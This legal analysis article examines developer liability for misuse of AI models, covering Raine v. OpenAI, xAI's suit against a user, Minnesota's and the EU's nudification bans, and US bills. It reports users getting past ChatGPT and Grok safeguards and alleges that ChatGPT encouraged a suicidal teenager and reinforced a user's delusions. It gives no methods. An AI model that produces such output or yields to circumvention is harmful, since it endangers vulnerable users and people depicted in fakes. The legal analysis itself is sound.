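| Refuse each sensitive factual question | High, since hunters, novelists and students ask them too | The gunman could not easily have found the answers elsewhere |
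| Assess a user's questions as a series | Lower, but OpenAI would have to analyze past conversations | The pattern was visible before the attack, and a refusal would have disrupted it |
| Send worrying patterns to a human reviewer | Strangers would read some innocent people's conversations | A reviewer would have acted in time, and the action would have stopped him |

The second design fits her allegations best. To support it, she needs the full conversations, including their dates, and some evidence that such a system was feasible in April 2025. If OpenAI was already using one for other dangers, such as suicide, that would help show feasibility. The third design would probably have the best chance of preventing a shooting, but it reopens the dispute over whether OpenAI had any duty to warn.

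### Ramakrishnan's case for negligence

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ketan Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, offers a qualified defense of negligence, which many legal scholars consider a poor tool for governing AI. He argues that foundation models (general-purpose models trained on very large amounts of data) do too many different things for a narrower rule to work well. Product liability, for instance, may not reach a developer that uses a model internally, releases its weights publicly, or stores them carelessly. It also focuses on consumers, while the victims of misuse are often strangers. A duty of reasonable care can apply in all of these settings.

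The argument against strict liability for misuse depends on who receives a model's benefits. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model brings society $100 million of benefit, of which the developer earns $30 million, and causes $40 million of harm through misuse that no reasonable safeguard could prevent. Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay for all the harm and would lose $10 million, so it would not release the model, even though society would be $60 million better off with it. Under negligence, a developer that took reasonable care would not have to pay for the harm and would release the model.

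That result is good for society as a whole, but the victims bear the $40 million. Supporters of strict liability can fairly object that a woman whose picture a stranger misused shouldn't have to subsidize everyone else's chatbot. Renee Henson, for example, whom Ramakrishnan cites, defends strict liability for catastrophic harms from AI. A developer-funded compensation fund could address the fairness objection without making each developer liable for everything, but a court deciding one lawsuit can't create such a fund. Strict liability would also spare victims the cost of proving what a reasonable developer would have done, a serious obstacle when the company has the logs and the engineers.

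Ramakrishnan proposes two changes to negligence law that would help such victims. One would widen the duty of care to cover economic and emotional injury when a model behaves much as a human would in committing a serious wrong. Under this rule, a woman could sue over a fake nude of herself without a physical injury, because a person who made and published the same picture would be committing a serious wrong. The pensioner who lost her savings could argue that the model had behaved like a partner in fraud. Both would still have to prove that the developer was careless.

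The other change, a malfunction doctrine, would help with that proof. Product liability already has one. If a new car's steering fails on an empty road, the owner may be able to reach a jury without identifying the faulty part, because steering doesn't normally fail in a sound car. Ramakrishnan would let a plaintiff reach the jury without further evidence of carelessness when a model's behavior closely resembles an intentional tort or a crime, or clearly violates legitimate expectations of safe performance. The developer could still win by showing the jury its tests and safeguards.

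It is uncertain how well this doctrine fits misuse. Something has plainly gone wrong when a model sends threats that nobody asked for, but a model that writes threats at a user's request has followed its instructions, and the wrong looks more like the user's. The usage policy could help the plaintiff. If a company announces that its model refuses to undress real people in pictures, the public can legitimately expect it to refuse, and a picture it makes anyway looks like a malfunction. A company could try to avoid this by announcing less, so courts would do better to base the expectation on what competent developers generally prevent.

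A second difficulty is that even a good safeguard sometimes fails. Steering in a well-made car almost never fails, so a failure is decent evidence of a defect. A model that refuses 99.9% of a million forbidden requests still fulfills 1,000 of them, and a careful developer might do no better. If each failure could reach a jury, developers might settle weak claims or make their models refuse whole subjects. A judge could reduce this risk by applying the doctrine only to failures that a competent developer would rarely allow, such as fulfilling a request in which the user openly states a criminal purpose.

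Ramakrishnan's main reservation is that the threat of liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, as it can discourage them from monitoring users. Society depends heavily on developers to discover these risks. Ramakrishnan calls liability alone "in certain respects perverse" and wants the government, or neutral experts, to check how developers investigate and reduce risks before anyone gets hurt.

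Negligence law gives developers a fairly strong incentive to look for misuse such as fake nudes and scams, which journalists, victims and rival companies already know about. The incentive is weak for a danger that only the developer is in a position to discover, because a plaintiff will struggle to prove that a reasonable company would have found something no outsider has heard of.

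## Does the user's breach of the terms excuse the developer?

A developer that failed to take reasonable care may still blame the user, who broke its rules and did the harm. It can argue that nobody could have foreseen the misuse, that the user's act was a superseding cause, that the user should bear part of the fault, or that the contract limits what it owes. Companies often make all four arguments together, although some would end the case and others would only reduce the damages.

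| Argument | When it defeats the claim | When it does less |
|---|---|---|
| Unforeseeable misuse | The misuse was so extraordinary that the law treats it as the only cause | If the misuse was foreseeable, it may still count as the user's fault |
| Superseding cause | The user's later act lay outside the risks that made the developer careless | If the argument fails, a jury can usually still give the user a share of the fault |
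| Shared fault | The injured person was careless, and state law bars the claim for that reason | In most states, the damages fall in proportion to the injured person's share |
| Contract | The injured person agreed to a valid release | A cap limits the sum, and an indemnity lets the developer recover it from the user |

### The arguments in *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. Their *First Amended Complaint* includes strict product liability and negligence claims, each for defective design and failure to warn. They are suing for themselves and as Adam's successors, which matters when OpenAI relies on its contract with him.

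In its answer on 25 November 2025, OpenAI blamed Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT, according to the NBC News report *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. It pointed out that its terms required users under 18 to have a parent's consent and prohibited using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm or circumventing its safeguards. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had reported recurring suicidal thoughts dating from several years before he used it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025)).

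OpenAI claimed that Adam's misuse had caused the harm "in whole or in part". OpenAI wins if a jury accepts "in whole" and pays less if it accepts only "in part". The company also blamed other people for failing to respond to Adam's "obvious signs of distress". That argument could hurt its defense, because Adam had described his distress to ChatGPT. According to Fortune (2025), the parents allege that OpenAI's own systems flagged 377 of his messages as self-harm content.

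The family replies that the problem was ChatGPT's design, not Adam's disobedience. Their lawyers' *News Alert* (2025) accuses OpenAI of twice removing suicide-prevention safeguards to make people use ChatGPT more. One change allegedly came two months before Adam's death, in a revision of the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Relaxed Self-Harm Safeguards Before Suicide, Suit Says* (2025)). The parents' lawyer, Jay Edelson, says OpenAI is faulting Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". He also says OpenAI rushed out GPT-4o, the model Adam used, without full testing. OpenAI says the model passed thorough mental health testing before release.

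The case is still undecided. On 30 January 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy ordered that it be handled together with other suits over ChatGPT and mental health. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13 suits in all, and MLex counted 12. By 1 December there were 33, all before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco, and the parties still disputed whether ChatGPT is a product or a service (The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026)). No ruling on the misuse defense has been reported.

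### Unforeseeable misuse

Under California's standard jury instruction, a manufacturer raising this defense must prove that the misuse was so highly extraordinary that it could not reasonably have foreseen it, and that the misuse should therefore count as the sole cause of the harm. A distressed teenager confiding in a chatbot that will talk about anything at any hour doesn't seem extraordinary, and OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to offer crisis resources to people like him.

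OpenAI has a better argument if it focuses on the circumvention. It can say that it expected users to mention suicide but could not have expected how far Adam would go to defeat its safeguards. Both sides agree that he got past some of ChatGPT's warnings, but his parents say it was easy. A jury might call the circumvention extraordinary if it took unusual skill and persistence, but OpenAI should have expected it if thousands of teenagers were doing the same thing. The company's test results and logs would probably be better evidence on this than the clause against circumvention, which mainly shows that OpenAI expected people to try.

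The defense also weakens with time. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died in April 2026, eight months after the Raines sued OpenAI. His father is among those now suing in San Francisco. By the time Mathias died, OpenAI had read a detailed complaint about a similar death, whatever it could have foreseen in early 2025.

### Superseding cause

A later act by someone else can be a superseding cause, meaning that it ends a careless person's responsibility, but usually not when the risk of that act is what made the conduct careless. A hotel that left its room keys on the counter is not excused because a thief took one. The American Law Institute's longstanding rule is the same even when the later act is a crime. If a user asks a chatbot for a bread recipe and then poisons the loaf, the poisoning would be a superseding cause if any act is, because giving out the recipe was not careless.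 But a user who asks for threats to send to a former partner, and then sends them, has done what a refusal was meant to prevent.

Suicide has traditionally been an exception, because courts treated it as a voluntary act that broke the chain of causation. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court held that a negligent defendant is liable for a suicide only if the defendant's conduct caused an uncontrollable impulse. A defendant who intended to cause serious distress is liable if the distress was a substantial factor in the death.

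The Raines' lawyers say the alleged removal of safeguards changes their theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct. That may not be enough under *Tate*, because a company can deliberately loosen a safeguard to keep users talking without intending to distress them. The family's stronger reply is that the older rule should not protect a company whose missing safeguard was supposed to prevent suicide. California courts have accepted a similar argument against hospitals that failed to protect suicidal patients. But those hospitals had taken charge of their patients, and OpenAI will say it never took charge of Adam.

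### Does banning a misuse prove that the developer foresaw it?

PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's 'misuse' of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* quotes OpenAI telling the court that its usage policies prohibit using ChatGPT for "suicide" or "self-harm". OpenAI would find it hard to rely on that prohibition while also calling the use unforeseeable. But the clause doesn't show that the company knew how often people raised the subject, or how its model would respond. Such a clause may show even less about what a start-up knew, because a start-up can copy its list of forbidden uses from a competitor.

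The main objection to using the clause as evidence is that it would push companies toward vaguer policies, because a company that had carefully listed the dangers could be worse off in court than one that had not.

Evidence law deals with a similar worry. When a company fixes a product after an accident, courts generally won't let the injured person use the fix to prove negligence, because that might discourage repairs. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), however, California's Supreme Court let plaintiffs use such evidence in strict liability cases. It reasoned that a mass producer would not risk many more lawsuits by leaving a defect in place just to keep a repair out of evidence. On their strict liability claims, the Raines may therefore be able to tell a jury that OpenAI added parental controls after Adam's death.

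The reasoning in *Ault* applies fairly well to usage policies. A developer needs specific bans so that it can suspend users and tell business customers what they may build. It would gain little by omitting a ban, because the legal test is what a reasonable developer would have anticipated, and a plaintiff can prove that with news reports, research and the developer's own tests. Still, a jury might treat a long list of bans as an admission of fault. A judge could reduce that risk by telling jurors that a ban may count against a claim that the misuse was unforeseeable, but is not itself evidence of carelessness.

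### Sharing the fault

If neither complete defense succeeds, the jury compares everyone's conduct. The user's breach helps the developer most at this stage, because a user who knowingly broke a clear rule and worked around several refusals deserves more of the blame than one who asked an innocent question.

Suppose a user misuses a model and badly injures a stranger. Her medical bills and lost earnings come to $4 million, and the jury values her non-economic loss, such as pain and disability, at $6 million. It finds the developer 30% at fault and the user, who has no money, 70% at fault.

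| Rule | What the developer owes | What the victim never receives |
|---|---|---|
| Several liability: each pays only its own share | 30% of $10 million = $3 million | $7 million |
| Joint liability: either can be made to pay everything | $10 million | Nothing |
| California's mixed rule | $4 million + 30% of $6 million = $5.8 million | $4.2 million |

California voters adopted the mixed rule in 1986 for personal injury and wrongful death claims based on comparative fault. It makes defendants jointly liable for economic loss but liable only for their own share of non-economic loss. A negligent defendant can use it even when the other wrongdoer acted deliberately. In *Weidenfeller v. Star & Garter* (1991), a jury found a bar 20% at fault for an attack on a customer and the attacker 75%, and the appeals court limited the bar's liability for the customer's non-economic loss to 20%. So the $5.8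 million figure should hold for a negligent developer, and probably also for a strictly liable one when the other wrongdoer is a user rather than a company that helped supply the product.

The mixed rule would not protect a developer that had committed an intentional tort. In *B.B. v. County of Los Angeles* (2020), California's Supreme Court held that the rule did not protect a sheriff's deputy who had committed battery, even though the jury had assigned him only 20% of the fault for a man's death. In the example, such a developer would owe the full $10 million. Ostrovsky (2025) reports that the Raines' new theory could raise the damages. This may be one way, although "intentional misconduct" in choosing a safeguard is not obviously an intentional tort like battery.

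California's rule is hard on victims whose losses are mostly non-economic, such as a woman whose classmates passed around a fake nude of her. If all $10 million in the example were non-economic, the developer would owe $3 million, the same as under several liability.

Florida normally uses several liability, under which each defendant pays only for its own share of the fault, but a developer might not be able to assign a share to a user who committed a violent crime. In *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), Florida's Supreme Court refused to let a store reduce its liability by assigning fault to a gunman who had shot a customer in its parking lot. Florida has since changed that rule for property owners, but not expressly for product makers. If the old rule still covers product makers, OpenAI could not reduce its share in the Florida State University suits by blaming the gunman.

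### When the user is the victim

In a suit over a user's own death, the user's fault reduces what the family can recover. If the user in the example had been the one who died, and was still 70% at fault, the developer would owe $3 million under all three rules. Joint liability protects a victim when another wrongdoer can't pay, but it doesn't make a defendant pay for the victim's own share. In Florida, a user's share above 50% would usually bar a negligence claim, and in Virginia and a few other states even a small share can.

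A jury might well assign Adam much less than 70%. California judges a minor's conduct by what a reasonably careful child of the same age, knowledge and experience would have done. Some courts also refuse to blame people for harming themselves when the defendant's job was to stop them. New Jersey's Supreme Court held in *Cowan v. Doering* (1988) that a hospital could not hold a suicidal patient's self-injury against her. OpenAI will say it runs a general chatbot, not a psychiatric ward. The jury would also have to weigh the 100 referrals, which support the claim that Adam ignored good advice. But if there were not many more than 100, and each followed a different flagged message, most of the 377 flagged messages got no referral.

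The same conversations can lead to claims over harm to the user and harm to someone else. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions. His estate is suing in federal court, and a separate suit over her death is part of the California proceedings. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the estate's case merely because of the state suit (The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). OpenAI can argue that Soelberg's own acts should reduce what his estate recovers. It can also respond to a claim for his mother's death by arguing that he was a superseding cause or asking the jury to assign him most of the fault, but it can't attribute his breach of the terms to her.

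The terms can even help a third party, because a developer can hardly say that it owes continued access to a user who has broken them. In another San Francisco case, a woman said that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan threats and violence against her. OpenAI had suspended his account, and the judge ruled that it must stay blocked and that OpenAI must give her lawyers his chat logs (Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*).

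### What the contract can and cannot do

OpenAI also relies on a "Limitation of liability" section in its terms, under which people use ChatGPT at their "sole risk" and agree not to treat its output as their only source of truth. The agreement about output would help OpenAI in a suit over a wrong tax figure, but it has little to do with the Raines' complaint that ChatGPT encouraged their son.

The promise about risk is broader, but Adam was 16, and California lets minors cancel most contracts. If a minor dies, the heirs or personal representative can cancel them. Canceling the contract would remove the argument that he had agreed to give up his claims, though a jury could still hear that he had ignored a rule or a warning. The parents also have their own claim for the loss of their son, and his acceptance of the terms was not a promise by them.

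The terms might give a developer more protection against claims by adult users, but California law limits that protection. A company cannot use a contract to excuse its own fraud or deliberate injury, and the state's Supreme Court confirmed in 2025 that it cannot cap damages for deliberate injury either. Releases of liability for gross negligence are also generally unenforceable, and a maker can't use its terms to escape strict liability for a defective product that injures a consumer.

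Under an indemnity like the one in Meta's Llama licenses, the developer in the California example would pay the victim $5.8 million and could then try to recover that sum from the user. The indemnity is valuable when the user is a large company that built a harmful product on the model, but it is worthless in this example because the user has no money.

### xAI's suit against a user

In July 2026, xAI sued a user in federal court in Texas, seeking damages, a ruling that he broke its terms, and an order permanently barring him from its platform. According to xAI, Grok at first refused his requests, and he deliberately defeated its safeguards to make explicit images from ordinary photographs. The Next Web reported that he faced separate criminal charges in South Carolina and had not publicly responded to the suit.

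If that is right, he deserves much of the blame, and if a victim sued xAI, the company would probably use his conduct to reduce its own share. In the California example, raising the user's share from 70% to 95% would cut the developer's bill from $5.8 million to $4.3 million, but the developer would still owe all of the economic loss.

The complaint could also help a victim. Courts generally let a party use its opponent's statements from an earlier lawsuit, so she could quote xAI's statement that Grok made the images after its safeguards failed. She would still have to prove that better safeguards were feasible, and xAI would stress how hard the user had worked to get around the existing ones.

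xAI's contract with the user doesn't require xAI to pass any damages on to the people in the photographs. Those people are not parties to the suit, so its outcome won't bind them. Even if the Texas court puts all the blame on the user, they can ask another court to find that xAI was careless too.

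## What existing statutes and proposed bills say about prohibited uses

Legislatures can settle many of these arguments before they reach court. Minnesota and the European Union have passed bans on AI tools that make fake nudes of real people, and the EU has also rewritten its general law on defective products. Most of the broader American measures are still bills or recommendations. Some would help injured people sue AI developers, and others would block such suits.

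Four questions help in comparing these measures: whose misuse each one covers, what the developer must have known or intended, what the developer can do to earn protection, and what a written prohibition achieves if the developer does nothing else.

### Minnesota's nudification law

Minnesota's nudification ban took effect on 1 August 2026. The state Senate had passed it unanimously, and all but one House member had supported it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). Under the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other service must not "allow a user to access, download, or use" it to nudify a picture, or nudify a picture on a user's behalf. Nobody may advertise a service that does these things.

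Nudifying an image of an identifiable person means showing an intimate part that the original did not show, realistically enough that a reasonable person would believe it belonged to the person pictured. The law takes its definition of an intimate part from Minnesota's criminal code, which includes the groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast of any human being, so the law covers more than full nudity.

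Neither the state nor a victim has to show that the company knew about the picture or wanted anyone to make it. The law has no exception for companies that took reasonable precautions. It also has no exception for consent, so a company whose tool makes a realistic fake nude of a willing adult still breaks it.

A developer with a strict usage policy could still argue that it doesn't "allow" the uses it prohibits. A landlord who bans smoking and evicts smokers doesn't allow smoking, even if a tenant sometimes lights up, but one who posts the same ban and hands out ashtrays arguably does. On this reading, a usage policy would help a developer only if the developer enforced it. But the rule against nudifying a picture on a user's behalf doesn't contain the word "allow". When a company runs the model on its own servers, its system makes the picture, so the company may have broken that rule even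 if its policy forbids this use.

The law exempts services that require a user's technical skill, meaning substantial individual skill and judgment in shaping the output. This protects ordinary photo-editing software, because a skilled person has to make the fake largely by hand. AI developers may also be able to invoke the exemption. For example, if Grok's safeguards were so good that only an expert could get a fake nude out of it, xAI could claim that Grok requires technical skill. A court might reject that claim because the exemption concerns skill in shaping the output, not in getting past a filter.

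The person depicted can sue for up to three times her actual damages, including mental anguish, plus punitive damages and legal fees. Unlike many negligence plaintiffs, she can sue without a physical injury. The attorney general can separately seek a civil penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. The penalties go into a state account for crime victims (Davis and Pampuch, 2026, *Nudification technology*).

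The law leaves section 230 unchanged, so an app store that merely distributes someone else's nudification app might still claim that immunity.

### xAI's challenge and the $50 billion example

xAI sued Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, on 27 July, arguing that the law violates the First Amendment. It complained that the law could cover shirtless men, harmless swimwear pictures and satire, such as an AI-generated image of two politicians as sumo wrestlers, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026). The broad definition of an intimate part makes the first two complaints plausible. The sumo picture is a weaker example if no reasonable viewer would believe that the bodies were really the politicians' own.

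xAI also calculated that a business whose users generated 100,000 forbidden images would face $50 billion in penalties. The multiplication is right, but the result is a maximum. A court could impose $1,000 an image instead, or $100 million in all. An earlier version of the bill set a penalty of at least $500,000, as a summary by the Minnesota House Research Department shows, and under that version $50 billion would have been the minimum.

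The final law also counts accesses, downloads and uses rather than images, so a session that produced 20 pictures might count once or 20 times. Because the court chooses the penalty amount, xAI could cite its safeguards and account suspensions to argue for a smaller one, even though they are not a defense to liability.

Judge Donovan Frank refused to block Minnesota's anti-nudification app law on 31 July and again on 4 September. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* reports that he relied mainly on the absence of irreparable harm and on xAI's delay in suing, which it did nearly three months after the governor signed the bill. He did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win. MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) adds that he called the constitutional issues complex and left them for later. xAI had told him it would suspend features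 for Minnesota users for fear of fines.

His second ruling was in effect for only four weeks. On 2 October the federal appeals court in St. Louis granted xAI an injunction blocking the law while the case continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The one-sentence order gave no reasons, so it offers little evidence of how the court views the First Amendment question.

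The order also might not protect other companies, or any company that a victim sues privately. xAI had asked the trial court to stop enforcement against xAI, and the attorney general is the only defendant.

The law's lack of an exception for consent may be Minnesota's biggest problem in the appeal. The state can cite what it calls a "staggering amount" of child sexual abuse material from AI products, and the harm that fake nudes do to adults. But it will have to explain why the law also forbids a picture that its subject requested. The EU has shown that a legislature can ban the abuse without banning such pictures.

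### The EU's ban and its exception for safeguards

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI systems, has banned nudification apps since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The amended text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers realistic images, video and audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity, made without that person's explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material.

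If a system's intended purpose is to make such material, a company may not put it on the EU market at all. For any other system, the ban applies only if both of these conditions are met:

1. The system's design, training, capabilities or features make such output reasonably foreseeable and reproducible, without significant technical modification.
2. The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards, including technical ones, to reliably prevent the output and to correct misuse that anyone has observed or reported.

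A general image editor with reasonable safeguards falls outside the EU ban on AI nudification apps. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of such safeguards.

A written prohibition counts for little under the Act, because a provider must still guard against predictable uses that it forbids. A system's intended purpose depends on what its provider states in instructions, advertising and technical documents, so a policy against undressing real people is some evidence of that purpose. But the Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use *outside* the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behavior, and it requires the safeguards to take such misuse into account.

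If the ban had applied in December 2025, xAI's policy would have helped it deny that Grok's purpose was to undress people. A regulator would then have asked how often Grok refused such requests and why X took eleven days to limit the feature.

The word "reliably" will be hard to apply, since even a good filter sometimes fails. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). Until the guidelines are final, companies have to judge for themselves how good a filter must be.

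In April, while the EU was still considering the amendment, AlgorithmWatch (2026), a group that studies the social effects of algorithms, argued that providers with appropriate security measures should not be liable for misuse by others. The final text gives hosted services much of that protection. It gives less to open-weight developers, who were AlgorithmWatch's particular concern. The Act exempts many systems under free and open-source licenses from its other rules, but not from this ban. An open-weight developer does not violate the ban if users would have to modify the system significantly before it could make these pictures. If the system can make them as soon as it is downloaded, the developer needs safeguards that work on users' own computers.

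A business that uses an AI system breaks the ban only if it uses the system for the purpose of making the forbidden material. The Act doesn't impose duties on people who use AI privately, so other laws have to cover a man who uses AI at home to make a fake nude image from a colleague's photograph.

*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reports that fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies the cap is the lower figure, so a start-up with €2 million in turnover would pay at most €140,000. That may not be enough to deter a site whose whole business is digitally undressing people. On the day after the ban began, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU. One day is too short to judge the ban,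 but regulators still have enforcement work to do.

None of the fine goes to the woman in the picture. To get compensation, she needs a claim under some other law.

### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The revised EU Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) counts AI systems as products and lets some victims claim compensation without proving carelessness. An injured person must instead prove that the product was defective, that she suffered a kind of damage the directive covers, and that the defect caused the damage. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date.

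Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use, which the preamble extends to misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances". Its examples are a machine operator who loses concentration and the predictable behavior of children. A teenager who confides suicidal thoughts to a homework chatbot fits that description fairly well. A man who uses AI to make a nude image from a colleague's photograph doesn't, because such misuse is hard to call reasonable even though it is easy to foresee.

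A victim of deliberate misuse may have a better argument, because the EU's Product Liability Directive requires courts to presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage she suffered. She could argue that the AI Act's ban on nudification is such a requirement. The developer would reply that the ban protects privacy and dignity, while the directive compensates mainly for physical and psychological injury.

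The developer's written rules give it very little protection from liability. According to the preamble, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A developer can't use its terms to exclude its liability to an injured person, and it can't pay her less because a third party, such as the user, also caused the damage, though her own fault can reduce what she receives.

The directive protects developers mainly by limiting the damage it covers to death, bodily injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property, and loss of data that was not for professional use. A pensioner's loss of her savings to a scammer is not on this list. The directive also excludes free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside a commercial activity.

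### Bills and recommendations in the United States

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would bring American law closer to the EU's. It would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers under federal law for careless design, inadequate warnings, breach of an express promise about the product, or an unreasonably dangerous defect. Its definition of harm includes financial and reputational injury and some psychological harm, so both the pensioner and the woman in the fake nude could sue. It would also restrict contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability.

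Under such a law, a written ban would be one fact among many about the design, and a plaintiff could use it to show that the developer foresaw the misuse. The main objection is that a general-purpose model has many foreseeable misuses, and a developer might have to defend itself before a jury over each one. The seriousness of this problem would depend largely on how strictly courts required proof of a better design.

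Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from liability for errors their AI makes when a professional such as a doctor or lawyer uses it to serve a client. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a model card and the main instructions that shape the model's behavior, explain the system's limits to professionals, and keep this information current. The protection would not cover reckless or willful misconduct.

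The RISE Act relies on the professional to check the output and answer for it. OpenAI's 2025 rule against tailored legal advice without professional review relies on professionals in the same way. But the Act would not help OpenAI in Nippon Life's suit, because the policyholder was allegedly using ChatGPT for her own case. The Act also has little bearing on deliberate misuse, such as a stalker's threats. Under the Act, however, a patient could lose her claim against a careless developer and have to rely on the doctor's insurance.

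As introduced in 2026, Illinois Senate Bill 3444 would protect developers of the most capable models from liability for "critical harms", such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or $1 billion in property damage. A developer would qualify if it had published its safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, so ordinary carelessness would not be enough to make it liable. If a careless developer's model helped someone kill 99 people, their families could sue for negligence, but if 100 people died, the developer might owe nothing. This rule is hard to defend unless something else, such as a regulator, makes developers take care.

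On 20 March 2026, the White House recommended a broader protection in its National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, a set of proposals to Congress. The protection would stop states from holding developers liable for "third parties' unlawful use of their models". As Tran (2026) describes it in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, the protection would not depend on safeguards or a written policy, so a developer that prohibited nothing would be as safe from these claims as one that enforced a strict policy.

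States could still enforce their laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety, but Tran thinks it would be hard to separate enforcing these laws from punishing developers for their users' conduct. California requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users in crisis. A company without one has broken its own duty, whatever its users did. But if a state required developers to keep monitoring users and to adapt their safeguards as misuse changed, a developer could argue that the state was really punishing it for what its users did. Tran expects legislatures would respond by passing narrower requirements.

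Minnesota's law would be a difficult case under the framework. Ellison could defend it as a rule about what an image tool may do, while xAI could point out that a violation usually starts with a user's request. The framework has no legal force unless Congress acts on it.

In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. The Next Web reported that the draft would also override some state laws, and that Anthropic called the wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Until it does, it is unclear whether a law like Minnesota's would survive. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

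Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes* reports that Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, is seeking legislation that would impose heavy fines, payments to victims and monitorship (outside supervision) on companies whose chatbots "participate in criminal activity". The law's effect would depend largely on the meaning of "participate". If a chatbot participates whenever a criminal uses its answer, the developer would be strictly liable and its written ban would not protect it. If the company has to know about the crime, the law would add little to existing rules on aiding and abetting except stronger penalties.

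None of the measures in the table protects a developer merely because the developer prohibited a use in writing. Federal bills not passed before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and need to be reintroduced.

| Measure | Whose misuse? | Required state of mind | What earns protection | Effect of a written ban alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota's nudification law (on hold) | Any user who nudifies a picture | None stated | A tool that requires the user's technical skill | Weak argument that the company did not "allow" the use |
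| EU nudification ban (applies since 2 December 2026) | Foreseeable misuse of an AI system | None stated for providers | Reasonable and adequate safeguards, unless nudification is the purpose | Evidence about the system's purpose |
| EU Product Liability Directive (products after 9 December 2026) | Foreseeable misuse that is "not unreasonable" | None | A product as safe as people may expect | Very little |
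| AI LEAD Act (federal bill) | Foreseeable misuse | Carelessness for some claims, none for others | A reasonably safe design and adequate warnings | One fact about the design, and evidence of foresight |
| RISE Act (federal bill) | Mainly errors in professional use | Recklessness or worse, if the developer qualifies | Published documents that the developer keeps current | None |
| Illinois SB 3444 (state bill) | Misuse that causes a critical harm | Recklessness or intent, if the developer qualifies | Published safety and transparency reports | None |
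| White House framework (recommendation) | Any third party's unlawful use | Irrelevant under state law | Nothing further | None needed |
| Florida attorney general's proposal | Crimes in which a chatbot "participates" | Depends on the meaning of "participates" | Depends on the final text | Probably little |

### Ball's exchange: certification for protection

The RISE Act and the Illinois bill would mostly reward developers for publishing documents. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a more demanding scheme, in which government would authorize several private bodies to oversee the developers of the most advanced models. Developers could choose whether to join one. If the body confirmed that a developer met a heightened standard of care, the law would protect that developer from tort claims over its customers' misuse. Developers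 that didn't join would face the ordinary law.

Companies update their models almost weekly, so a statute that regulates models above a certain size soon covers the wrong ones. Ball therefore proposes overseeing the whole company, including its research and internal use of AI. He doubts that a single government regulator could adapt quickly enough, so he would have several private bodies do this under government supervision. They could try different methods and compete on cost.

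Ball also says that such a system should encourage developers to, for example, make safeguards harder to defeat, monitor for illicit requests, publish information about risks, and let the government test models before release. A usage policy alone would therefore not count toward a developer's certificate, but monitoring that made the policy effective could. Ball concedes, but does not resolve, the problem that open-weight developers often can't monitor use and that anyone with a model's weights can remove its safeguards.

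The protection would cover tort claims but not claims under consumer protection or civil rights statutes. If xAI were certified, Virginia and Oregon could still sue it for misleading the public about Grok, but the women in the pictures might lose their negligence claims.

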